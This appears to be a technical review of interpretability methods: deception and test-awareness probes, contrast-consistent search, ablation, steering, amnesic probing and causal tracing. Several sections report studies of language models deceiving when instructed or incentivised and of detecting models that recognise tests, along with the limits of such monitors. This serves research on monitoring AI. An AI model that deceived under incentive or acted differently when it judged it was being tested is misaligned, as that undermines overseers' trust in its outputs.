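Kumar argues that the two system prompts produced small differences in style, which the probes learned to use. Larger models follow style instructions more closely, so a request for pirate talk overwrites more of these differences. The differences were not obvious in the choice of words, since a classifier that used only word frequencies scored about 0.56 at best on the original data.

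The models had also answered correctly in 29–41% of the cases labelled deceptive, despite the instruction to lie. At the two sizes Kumar checked, 4B and 27B, the probes detected both these failed lies and the successful ones with AUROCs of 0.998 or higher. They were therefore detecting something that follows from the deceptive instruction, whether or not the answer was false. Such a probe might help to spot malicious instructions, but those scores are little evidence of whether it would detect a model that deceives without being told to.

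### Deception without instructions

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested that case in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. One set of prompts told the model to be honest or deceptive. The other gave it an incentive to deceive but no instruction, and a second language model judged whether each reply was honest. Luikham trained probes on each set and tested them on both. These are the AUROCs:

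| Training data | Tested on instructed deception | Tested on spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous | 0.999 | 0.981 |

Probes trained on spontaneous deception performed almost as well on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception transferred less well to spontaneous deception, but still scored 0.918, well above chance.

The gap was larger when the probes also classified the kind of deception. Probes trained on instructed data correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, compared with 99.5% of honest replies. Probes trained on spontaneous data correctly classified 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions.

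One reason may be that the instruction determines the label in the instructed data, so a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction. In the spontaneous data, honest and deceptive replies both follow prompts with an incentive to deceive. A probe trained and tested on the last token of those prompts scored just 0.604, so the prompts alone are weak predictors of deception. Luikham similarly proposes that noisier labels may have reduced the probes' reliance on features of one setting. Luikham also suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, which would make it the better training material. The results come from one model, and the judge agreed with a human rater on 85% of fabrication ratings and 82% of omission ratings.

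### One probe or several?

Poor transfer could also mean there is no single property to find. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure, and trained a probe on each pair. They compared these probes on ten datasets of replies from Gemma 2 9B Instruct. The probe trained on the original honest-or-deceptive pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement, chosen on separate validation data, reached 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797.

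The largest gain was on part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they otherwise report as true. The original probe scored 0.374 there, ranking honest replies as more deceptive than dishonest ones, while a probe for lying under pressure scored 0.697. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asks about known software problems in the 737 MAX. The original probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, but a probe for overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the original probe reacts when the model departs from its assigned role, which here would have required a lie.

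The 0.797 partly reflects hindsight, since the best of 16 probes on a dataset will look good partly by luck. Natarajan and colleagues therefore generated a new dataset for each kind of deception and tested the probe designed for it. The matching probe beat the original probe in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three specialised probes in only 8. Many of the probes also gave similar scores to the same replies, which suggests that the 16 labels correspond to fewer directions. Choosing a probe to suit a known risk seems reasonable, but the right number of probes is unclear.

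Kumar reports even worse transfer between datasets. In the 27B model, a probe trained on the factual questions scored 0.147 on examples from MASK. Retraining at the layer that suited the new dataset did not help on average, so Kumar concludes that different kinds of deception occupy different regions of activation space. The same result could arise if probes learned a different shortcut from each dataset. Both studies found that probes trained and tested on the same deception dataset are nearly perfect, which fits either explanation.

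### Dropping the labels

A probe can learn the wrong property from its labels, so one alternative is to train it without them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues proposed such a method, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It looks for a model's knowledge of what is true by using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

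*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) gives the example "Are cats mammals?" The researcher writes the question once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and records the activation for each version. Averaged over many questions, the most prominent difference between the two versions is simply the word "Yes" or "No". To remove it, CCS normalises the "Yes" activations and the "No" activations separately. A linear probe then assigns each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average over all questions of

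[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. Giving both versions a probability of 0.5 would achieve this, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises that solution. Both terms are zero if the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0, or the reverse, so the researcher still has to work out which end of the direction means "true".

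This formula rewards any property that holds for exactly one of the two answers to each question, whether or not that property is truth. If every prompt also includes a user's guess, for example, one answer agrees with the user and the other does not, so a probe for agreement can achieve the same loss as a probe for truth. With n questions, there are 2ⁿ possible selections of one answer from each pair, and each has a loss of zero. A linear probe on a few thousand activation entries can produce many of these selections, so the result depends on which one is easiest to find.

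Farquhar and colleagues made this objection in 2023, arguing that CCS finds whichever suitable feature is most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the normalisation step removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", but the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge. CCS classified statements accurately on the data Burns and colleagues used. To test whether it stays accurate when another feature competes with truth, a researcher needs labelled examples in which the two disagree.

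### How well the remedies work

Researchers can use a crossed design to train a probe as well as to test one. Devbunova trained new probes on all four groups of prompts and tested them on a held-out fifth of the data. The new probes labelled 7.2% of rewritten ShareGPT requests as tests, down from 94.5%, and 100% of MuTual lines as tests, up from 0%. Performance on the other two groups barely changed. Llama's activations therefore contain a linear signal that separates the test groups from the ordinary groups regardless of their layout.

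Devbunova interprets this signal as evaluation context, but it could instead reflect the topics ShareGPT users write about, since both ordinary groups come from ShareGPT and neither test group does. The new probe's perfect score on MuTual is suspicious because those opening lines contain so little evidence of a test. The probe also labelled none of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts as tests. A stronger check would be to train the probe on some sources and test it on entirely different ones.

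Crossed designs also grow quickly, because each additional yes-or-no property doubles the number of groups. Controlling for five properties instead of one takes 64 groups instead of four. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead builds its probe from just 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair set the same task and match in style, length and topic, but the wording of one suggests a test and that of the other suggests ordinary use. Matching removes many shortcuts at once, but the wording still differs, so a probe trained on explicit mentions of a benchmark may learn to detect those mentions. The probe's test sets include WildChat, a collection of real chats, and GSM8K, a set of maths problems, so comparing those two would reintroduce differences in format.

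Hard negatives are examples that share the suspected shortcut but lack the target, such as sarcastic falsehoods for a deception probe. Gupta and colleagues recommend routinely testing probes on them, and their own results show how much this can reveal. They did not retrain the probes on these examples, so it is unclear from their study whether retraining would fix the errors. Luikham's honest replies to prompts with an incentive to deceive are hard negatives of a kind, and the probes trained on them transferred well. But Luikham did not vary this feature separately from the others, so it may not be why the probes transferred well.

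To test more varied training data, Kumar trained new probes on plain answers and on answers in four of the eight styles, then tested them on the other four. Their mean AUROC was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. The original 27B probe had averaged 0.485 on those four styles, so this looks like a complete recovery, and Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the whole problem.

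Much of that recovery came from moving the 27B probe from layer 27 to layer 34 in the second experiment. At layer 34, a probe trained only on plain answers already averaged 0.921 on the four unfamiliar styles, so the varied data added about 0.06, roughly the same gain as at 4B. Varied data may also have helped indirectly, because Kumar chose the new layer during the second experiment. But each style in the training data came with the same two kinds of system prompt, one honest and one deceptive. As Kumar acknowledges, the improved probes may simply be better at recognising an instruction to deceive.

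## Does the model use what a probe finds?

A crossed design can show that a probe detects tests and not just their layout, but not that what it detects affects the model's behavior. The model uses a decodable property if changing only the representation of that property would change the model's output. To test this, researchers have to intervene on the activations along a chosen direction, and the probe's own weights can be a poor choice even though they are the obvious one.

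### A decoder's weights and the signal's pattern

Suppose a layer has only two units, with activations x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where s is the concept, say +1 for a test and −1 for ordinary use, and n is unrelated noise. A probe that reads only unit 1 can make mistakes when the noise is large. The best linear probe calculates x₁ − x₂ = s and makes none. Its weights, (1, −1), are equal in size, although unit 2 carries no information about the concept and the probe uses it only to cancel the noise.

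Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues used this example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013) to warn neuroscientists about reading too much into a classifier's weights. In their version, s is a brain signal and the noise is something like a heartbeat that two sensors pick up. A surgeon who used large weights to locate a brain function might cut in the wrong place.

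They distinguish a decoder's weights, which describe how to extract a signal from the data, from the signal's pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. For a linear probe with weights w, the pattern is

a = Σw / Var(w · x),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Each entry of a is the covariance between one unit and the probe's output, divided by the variance of that output. In the two-unit example the output is s, which varies with unit 1 but not with unit 2, so the pattern is (1, 0). The difference of means points the same way, because the noise averages out. This is one reason why logistic regression and the difference of means can produce such different directions from the same data.

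A probe can even give an uninformative unit more weight than an informative one. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct label and the second has almost none. The best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that such cases also make it hard to say what "using" a unit means. If n changes, both units change together and the probe's output stays the same, but overwriting unit 2 alone changes the output. Whether the probe uses unit 2 therefore depends on which intervention one means.

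The pattern shows where the concept appears in the activations, but not whether any later layer reads it. If the next layer reads only unit 2, the network doesn't use s at all, even though s is perfectly decodable.

### Removing a property and adding one

The simplest causal test is to ablate a direction by projection. The researcher replaces the activation h with

h̃ = h − (h · û)û,

where û is the direction scaled to length 1 and h · û is how far the activation extends along it. The network then continues from h̃, and the researcher compares its output with that of the normal run.

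The result can depend heavily on the choice of û. In the two-unit example, these are the activations after three kinds of removal:

| Intervention | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | s + n | n |
| Project out the probe's weights, (1, −1) | n + s/2 | n + s/2 |
| Project out the pattern, (1, 0) | 0 | n |
| Subtract the probe's output along the pattern | n | n |

Projecting out the weights stops the original probe from working, but it also puts half of s into unit 2, which had none before. If the next layer read only unit 2, its input would change, and a researcher who saw the output change would wrongly conclude that the network had been using the concept. Projecting out the pattern removes s completely, but it also removes the noise from unit 1, which is a side effect if the network needs that "noise". The operation in the final row, h − (w · h)a, removes only s. LEACE, an erasure method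 that Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, is a general version of this operation.

Steering adds a direction instead of removing it:

h̃ = h + αû,

where α sets the strength. Adding the probe's weights would raise unit 1 and lower unit 2, a combination that a real change in s never produces. Adding the pattern would raise unit 1 alone, as a real change does. Even with a good direction, a large α can push the activations outside the range that ordinary inputs produce.

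Both tests can also miss a property that the model uses. If the network keeps a second copy of s in another unit or at a later layer, ablating the first copy may have no effect. A single direction may capture only part of a nonlinear representation. Activation patching copies an activation from a different run. Barez and colleagues describe it as testing whether the information is sufficient to produce a behaviour, while removal tests what happens without it.

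### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) made removal a systematic test of whether a model uses what a probe finds. They tested whether grammatical properties in the last layer of BERT, an early transformer, help it predict words.

One projection rarely removes a property completely, so they repeated the step. They trained a linear classifier for the property, projected out the directions it used, and trained another classifier on what remained. They stopped when a new classifier was at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

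BERT could see the word it was predicting in these runs, so it was right about 94% of the time before any removal.

| Property | Directions removed (of 768) | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction after removal (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
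| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The last two rows show most clearly that a probe can find information the tested part of the model does not use. Probes detected the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for guessing, yet removing that information did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have finished using it in earlier layers.

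Removing the 12 part-of-speech tags, by contrast, lowered accuracy by about 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions. To check whether they had removed too much, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct tags back as extra inputs and retrained the final step. Accuracy rose to 97.3%, so the missing tags were enough to explain the drop.

The result for grammatical relations is much less convincing. Removing 738 of 768 directions leaves very little information of any kind, and removing random directions was almost as destructive. Giving the labels back restored accuracy to only 73.8%. The two-unit example shows how repeated projection can remove other information along with the target. After the first projection, both units contain n + s/2, so a second classifier can still find traces of s. Projecting out that classifier's direction sets both units to zero, which also removes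 n. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reproduces the overall results with the original method, but proposes replacing it with LEACE or with projection along the difference of means, which should remove the target more precisely.

Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the damage from removing it. This is weak evidence about probes in general, because they compared only six properties, which differ in their number of labels. The result for phrase boundaries also depends on the setting. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, as it did in training, removing information about where phrases start or end lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. These effects are small, but they make it harder to say that BERT's last layer doesn't use phrase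 boundaries.

### Which parts of a probe matter

Researchers had earlier found the same problem with single neurons. In image classifiers, some neurons respond strongly to one class of picture and hardly at all to others, and linear probes rank these selective neurons as the most important. *Much Easier Said Than Done* (2022) examined groups of neurons in four image networks (AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101) and found that ablating the selective ones did little or no damage. The neurons that probes picked out were only weakly related to those whose removal hurt performance. A highly selective neuron can contribute very little to later layers, and selectivity combined with a neuron's average activity predicted the damage better.

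Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for a language model in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They studied a probe for true and false statements in Gemma 2 9B Instruct. They told the model to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. At layer 20, just before the answer, the probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to a small change in each feature. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, although chance would give fewer than one. Features that ranked highly on both lists formed a "shared" set.

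Tiwari and colleagues ablated sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. They also measured how much each ablation changed the probe's score, relative to the score's normal size.

| Features ablated | Answers flipped (%) | Shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Best match to the probe, counting how active each feature is | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
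| Best match to the probe's weights alone | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity alone | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.00 |

Removing the features closest to the probe's weights moved the probe's score three times as far as removing the shared features did, but flipped half as many answers. It also took away more of the activation (13.9% of its length, compared with 5.7%), so the size of the edit does not explain why fewer answers flipped. In a separate test, Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half the statements and removed them on the other half. Removing the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, and removing an equal number of features found only by the probe flipped 8.5%. This gap is much narrower than the one in the paper's headline comparison of 27% with 6%, which uses a larger shared set.

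The paper's title is stronger than its findings. Ablating the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the probe had found something the model uses. It would be a mistake, though, to infer from the probe's weights alone that the best-matching features were responsible. Haufe and colleagues warned against the same inference, and in both cases the remedy was to consider the activations as well as the weights.

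The flipped answers are also not evidence that the ablation made the model honest. In a sample of 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. The study covers one model and mainly one probe, so it is unclear how often the two rankings would disagree for other models and probes.

### Errors that steering did not correct

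Two 2026 studies tried and failed to correct models' mistakes by steering along the same directions that probes used to detect them.

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer each medical exam question ten times. The study focuses on wrong answers to questions that the model got right in at least six of the ten attempts. A probe distinguished these errors from the model's other errors with 71.6% accuracy, modestly better than the 66.7% from always guessing the more common type. A probe that distinguished the same errors from correct answers was 81.5% accurate.

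Liu then tried 29 steering set-ups, with different directions, layers and strengths, on up to 1,273 test questions. None reliably improved accuracy. Steering changed 38–56% of the answers in the three conditions that Liu examined in detail, but it introduced at least as many errors as it corrected. Liu also steered refusals successfully with the same code, so a programming error is unlikely.

Projecting out the error direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while projecting out ten random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. The error direction is largely the same as the direction that separates wrong answers from right ones in general. Liu therefore suggests that the signal is entangled with the computation that produces the answer, so any push along it disturbs both. Liu also accepts an alternative explanation, that correct reasoning depends on this direction. If so, the model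 does use what the probe found, but not in a way that helps anyone fix its mistakes.

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) studied hallucinations, in this case wrong answers to trivia questions. They tested seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters on 500 questions. Their probes detected wrong answers with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73. To steer the models, they took the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers and added it at one layer, just before the model began its answer. They tried six strengths on each model, and no wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

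Roy and colleagues suggest that the direction may only correlate with hallucination, or that a single push at a single place may be the wrong intervention. A simpler reason to expect failure is that a direction separating right answers from wrong ones does not contain the missing facts. If a model never learned who wrote a certain novel, making its activations look more like those for correct answers won't supply the name. The two smallest models answered only 10% and 13% of the questions correctly, so many of their errors probably came from missing facts. Liu's results are harder to explain this way, because the model usually got those questions right.

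### Different peaks for decoding and use

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared probing and ablation at different layers of the same models. They asked whether models trained on both images and text use image-related representations when reasoning about text alone. For each model, they calculated the axis from the average image representation to the average text representation, then projected it out while the model answered written questions.

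In Chameleon-7B, removing the axis at layer 5 lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on a navigation task, which asks whether a list of directions leads back to the starting point. Accuracy on logic problems rose by 5.6 points. Removing the axis at layer 20 had almost no effect on navigation.

Probe accuracy barely reflected this difference. A linear probe on the full activation distinguished navigation prompts from logic prompts perfectly at all 32 layers, probably because the two tasks use different words. A probe that read only the position along the axis was 100% accurate at layer 5, but it also averaged 98% across layers 7 to 15. A researcher could have used it to rule out the later layers, where accuracy dropped to 68%, but not to pick out layer 5.

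BAGEL, which has separate pathways for understanding and generating images, showed a larger gap between what the probe could decode and what the model used. Along the axis for the understanding pathway, the probe was most accurate at layers 25 to 27, at 70–74%, but ablating that axis throughout layers 21 to 27 did not harm performance on navigation more than on logic.

Zhang and colleagues also report the reverse case, a direction that affects performance but is hard to decode from. At layer 8 of Qwen3-VL-8B, this direction distinguished navigation prompts from logic prompts with only 54% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%. Yet ablating it did far more damage on questions about coloured objects than ablating any of 100 random directions. Navigation was nearly unaffected, so the probe and the ablation tested different tasks, which weakens the contrast.

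### When a correlate is enough

A failed intervention is weak evidence that a model does not use a property, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong direction. Zhang and colleagues first calculated the axis for their larger model, Chameleon-30B, without running real images through it. Ablating this axis had no selective effect in any of 19 combinations of layers and strengths. They then recalculated the axis from the model's normal processing of real images. Removing the new axis from the middle layers cut navigation accuracy from 57.6% to 24.0% and left logic almost unchanged. Had they stopped at the first result, they would have concluded that scaling up the model had made the axis irrelevant.

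Liu's negative result has a similar limit. Training a small nonlinear network to edit the activations, instead of adding a fixed direction to them, raised accuracy by 2.8 points. The network corrected 140 answers but spoiled 104, so it was hardly a practical remedy. Still, the gain suggests that the failure was partly due to the steering method.

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the property. Haufe and colleagues contrast a surgeon, who needs to know where a brain function is located, with a device that helps paralysed patients communicate, which only has to decode the patient's brain state accurately. A monitor that flags a model's answers for human review is more like the device. Liu trained a probe to predict whether an answer was correct and used it to choose which answers to withhold. Keeping the 60% of answers with the highest scores raised accuracy by 5.5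 points, to 72.3%, even though steering had not corrected any answers.

A monitor still has to outperform simpler signals. Liu's probe had an AUROC of 0.610 on the test questions, ahead of 0.569 for the best of five standard measures of uncertainty. Asking the model how confident it was gave 0.635, though this required a different prompt and made its answers worse. In Roy and colleagues' study, the probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers outperformed the probe in five of seven models. For Pythia-6.9B, the AUROC was 0.761 for the probabilities and 0.660 for the probe. But the probe could flag a question before the model had written anything.

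A correlate must also remain reliable when conditions change. Liu's probe scored 0.716 on held-out answers generated the same way as its training data, but its score dropped to 0.610 when conditions changed. Liu attributes most of the drop to a change in the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are.

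## What does causal tracing locate?

Ablation and steering require the researcher to pick a direction first, but activation patching doesn't, because the researcher copies a whole activation from one run of the network into another and measures how the output changes. Researchers mostly use it for localisation, or finding the components that produce a behaviour. The best-known version, causal tracing, began as an attempt to find where a language model stores facts.

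### One fact, three runs

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, using prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". They mainly studied GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The method uses three kinds of run.

In the clean run, the model reads the normal prompt and the researcher stores every activation. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings (the initial word vectors) of the tokens in "Space Needle". The noise is about three times as large as the normal variation in the embeddings, so the model loses information about the subject and will probably answer wrongly. The third run starts with the same noise, but the researcher replaces the corrupted activation at one layer and one token position with the clean one, and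 the later layers compute from the result. Repeating the third run for every layer and position produces a map of where a clean activation restores the answer "Seattle".

Let P be the probability of "Seattle" in the clean run, P* its probability in the corrupted run, and P*(h) its probability in the corrupted run after the researcher restores activation h. Then

total effect = P − P*

indirect effect of h = P*(h) − P*.

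*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for a similar prompt. Noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.301, the activation's indirect effect would be 0.3.

Across 1,000 facts, Meng and colleagues found an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. They also found strong effects in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there. When they restored MLP and attention outputs separately, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points at the last subject token and the attention outputs only 1.6.

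In another test, they restored a clean state but kept the MLP outputs at that position corrupted. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. Keeping the attention outputs corrupted instead did not produce this pattern. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers respond to the subject by adding stored facts about it to the residual stream, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

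*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a similar pattern in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. It also reports a strong effect in the earliest attention blocks at the last subject token, probably because the model is joining the pieces of the subject's name there.

### Does tracing predict where edits work?

If MLP blocks store facts, changing their parameters should change the facts. Meng and colleagues built an editing method, ROME, on this idea. It treats the second matrix W of an MLP block as a memory that turns a key, the pattern of neuron activations for a subject, into a value, the block's output. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first finds an output v that makes it predict "Paris". It then adjusts W so that Wk = v for the Space Needle's key k, while changing the other stored pairs as little as possible. On a standard test of 10,000 edits, GPT-2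 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

This looks like confirmation of the tracing result, but an edit that works at the traced layer might have worked just as well elsewhere. Hase and colleagues therefore compared tracing and editing fact by fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the layers 4–9 that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit. For each fact, they applied ROME to nine different layers, one at a time, and calculated

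rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before),

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 is a complete success.

At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13. Facts that seemed to be stored at that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to overwrite there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

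That comparison left little variation for tracing results to predict, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. The variants that Hase and colleagues tried next are more informative because they make editing progressively more like tracing.

| Editing problem | What the edit should do |
|---|---|
| Error injection (the original problem) | Make the model give a chosen false answer |
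| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gives when the subject is noisy |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer less likely |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely |
| Fact forcing | Make the true answer more likely when the subject is noisy |

They combined these problems with four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT, and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five. Constrained fine-tuning limits how far any parameter can move. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in edit success. Tracing explained at most a further 3.2%, although much more was left to explain. The clearest positive relationship between tracing and edit success was for fact forcing with fine-tuning, where the edit uses the same kind of noisy input as tracing. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

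The main finding also held for GPT-2 XL, a second set of facts, several window sizes, and a localisation method that sets activations to zero. Both models are small by current standards, and all the prompts were short English statements of fact, so the result may not extend to other kinds of knowledge.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing involve different questions. Tracing is used to find where the activations carry information about a fact during a particular run, whereas editing requires knowing where a change to the parameters can best alter the answer. These locations can easily differ because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit to one layer may outweigh what several others contribute.

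Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) give an example in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* that fits this explanation. They used ROME to change Elon Musk's birthplace in GPT-2 XL from South Africa to Germany, and converted the residual stream after each layer into token scores. In the original model, no sign of South Africa appeared among the ten highest-scoring tokens until layer 39. After an edit to layer 17, "Germany" was already the highest-scoring token at layer 24. The edit produced the requested answer, but the model did not process the edited fact like an ordinary one.

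Benz and colleagues also found that the traced layer depends on the wording of a fact. These are their results for GPT-2 XL:

| Prompt | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |

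They looked at only a handful of facts and call the work exploratory. The rewordings may also require somewhat different processing, since "in the city of" indicates more explicitly than "structure in" that the answer is a city. The traced layers still tended to fall in the same region of the model, so causal tracing may be able to identify a range of layers even if it can't identify a specific layer.

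Tracing was also useful for choosing a token position. ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than at other tokens, as Meng and colleagues' maps suggested.

### Corruption, metric and window

A causal tracing map also depends on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared adding noise to the subject with replacing it with a similar one, such as changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". They used 145 pairs of prompts and restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak hardly stood out with replacement. Across several settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

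Noise may exaggerate the peak by putting the model in a state that no real text would cause. Zhang and Nanda found some evidence for this in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". Attention heads called name movers copy the correct name to the output. On normal prompts, these heads gave "Mary" an average of 58% of their attention. When "Mary" replaced the second "John", the correct answer became "John", and the heads switched their attention to that name. With noise instead of the swap, the heads gave 26% to one name and 21% to the other.

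Zhang and Nanda then restored an earlier group of heads that controls where the name movers attend. On a scale where 1 is full recovery, the model's preference for the correct name returned to 1.04 after replacement but only 0.49 after noise. The noise had evidently disrupted something besides the information those earlier heads carry. They recommend replacement where possible, but don't claim that noise always inflates results. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacement produced the sharper peak.

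Causal tracing with a replacement prompt reveals only components that respond differently to the two prompts, so it misses any that respond the same way to both, however important they are. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Replacing "Colosseum" with "Louvre" locates components that respond to the landmark, while translating the sentence into Italian locates those that respond to the language. Tracing test awareness would require a test prompt and a non-test prompt that are otherwise similar. Swapping a benchmark question for a chat message would locate components that respond to layout as well as context, the same problem that Devbunova found in probes.

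The output metric matters because probability does not increase evenly with the model's scores, called logits. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and d is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. The probability of the correct answer is then 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). A component that adds 2 to d has the same effect on the logit difference wherever d starts, but it raises the probability from 27% to 73% if d starts at −1 and only from 0.1% to 0.7% if d starts at −7.

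This choice affects one of Meng and colleagues' main findings, the importance of the last subject token. Zhang and Nanda added up the MLP effects across layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise and logit difference, the middle tokens of the subject matter more than the last one.

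Probability can also hide components that work against the correct answer. If corruption has already reduced its probability to 0.03, restoring a harmful component can lower it by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda missed one such attention head in GPT-2 small when they used probability but found it with logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that logit difference can mislead too, because a patch that damages the model may lower the wrong answer's score and appear to help. Researchers should therefore also look at the scores of the correct and wrong answers separately.

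The third choice is how many layers to restore together. Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of several adjacent MLP blocks at once. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each block alone and adding up the effects. Restoring the blocks together produced peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed effects for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers. When single layers were restored, the peak at layer 15 was fairly weak. Several layers may have an effect together that none has alone, so a peak in such a map is an effect of the whole window, not of the layer at its centre.

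### Restoring a component and damaging it

Causal tracing copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. A researcher can also copy corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the clean ones were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda call these procedures denoising and noising, and use logic gates to show that they are not symmetric.

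In a simple example, two components, A and B, feed into a third. A and B are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1.

| Run | A | B | AND output | OR output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A restored | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean, with A damaged | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

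With the AND gate, restoring A does nothing because B is still corrupted, but damaging A breaks the behaviour. With the OR gate, restoring A brings the behaviour back, but damaging A does nothing because B still works. Causal tracing can therefore miss components that only work together, and ablation can miss components that duplicate each other.

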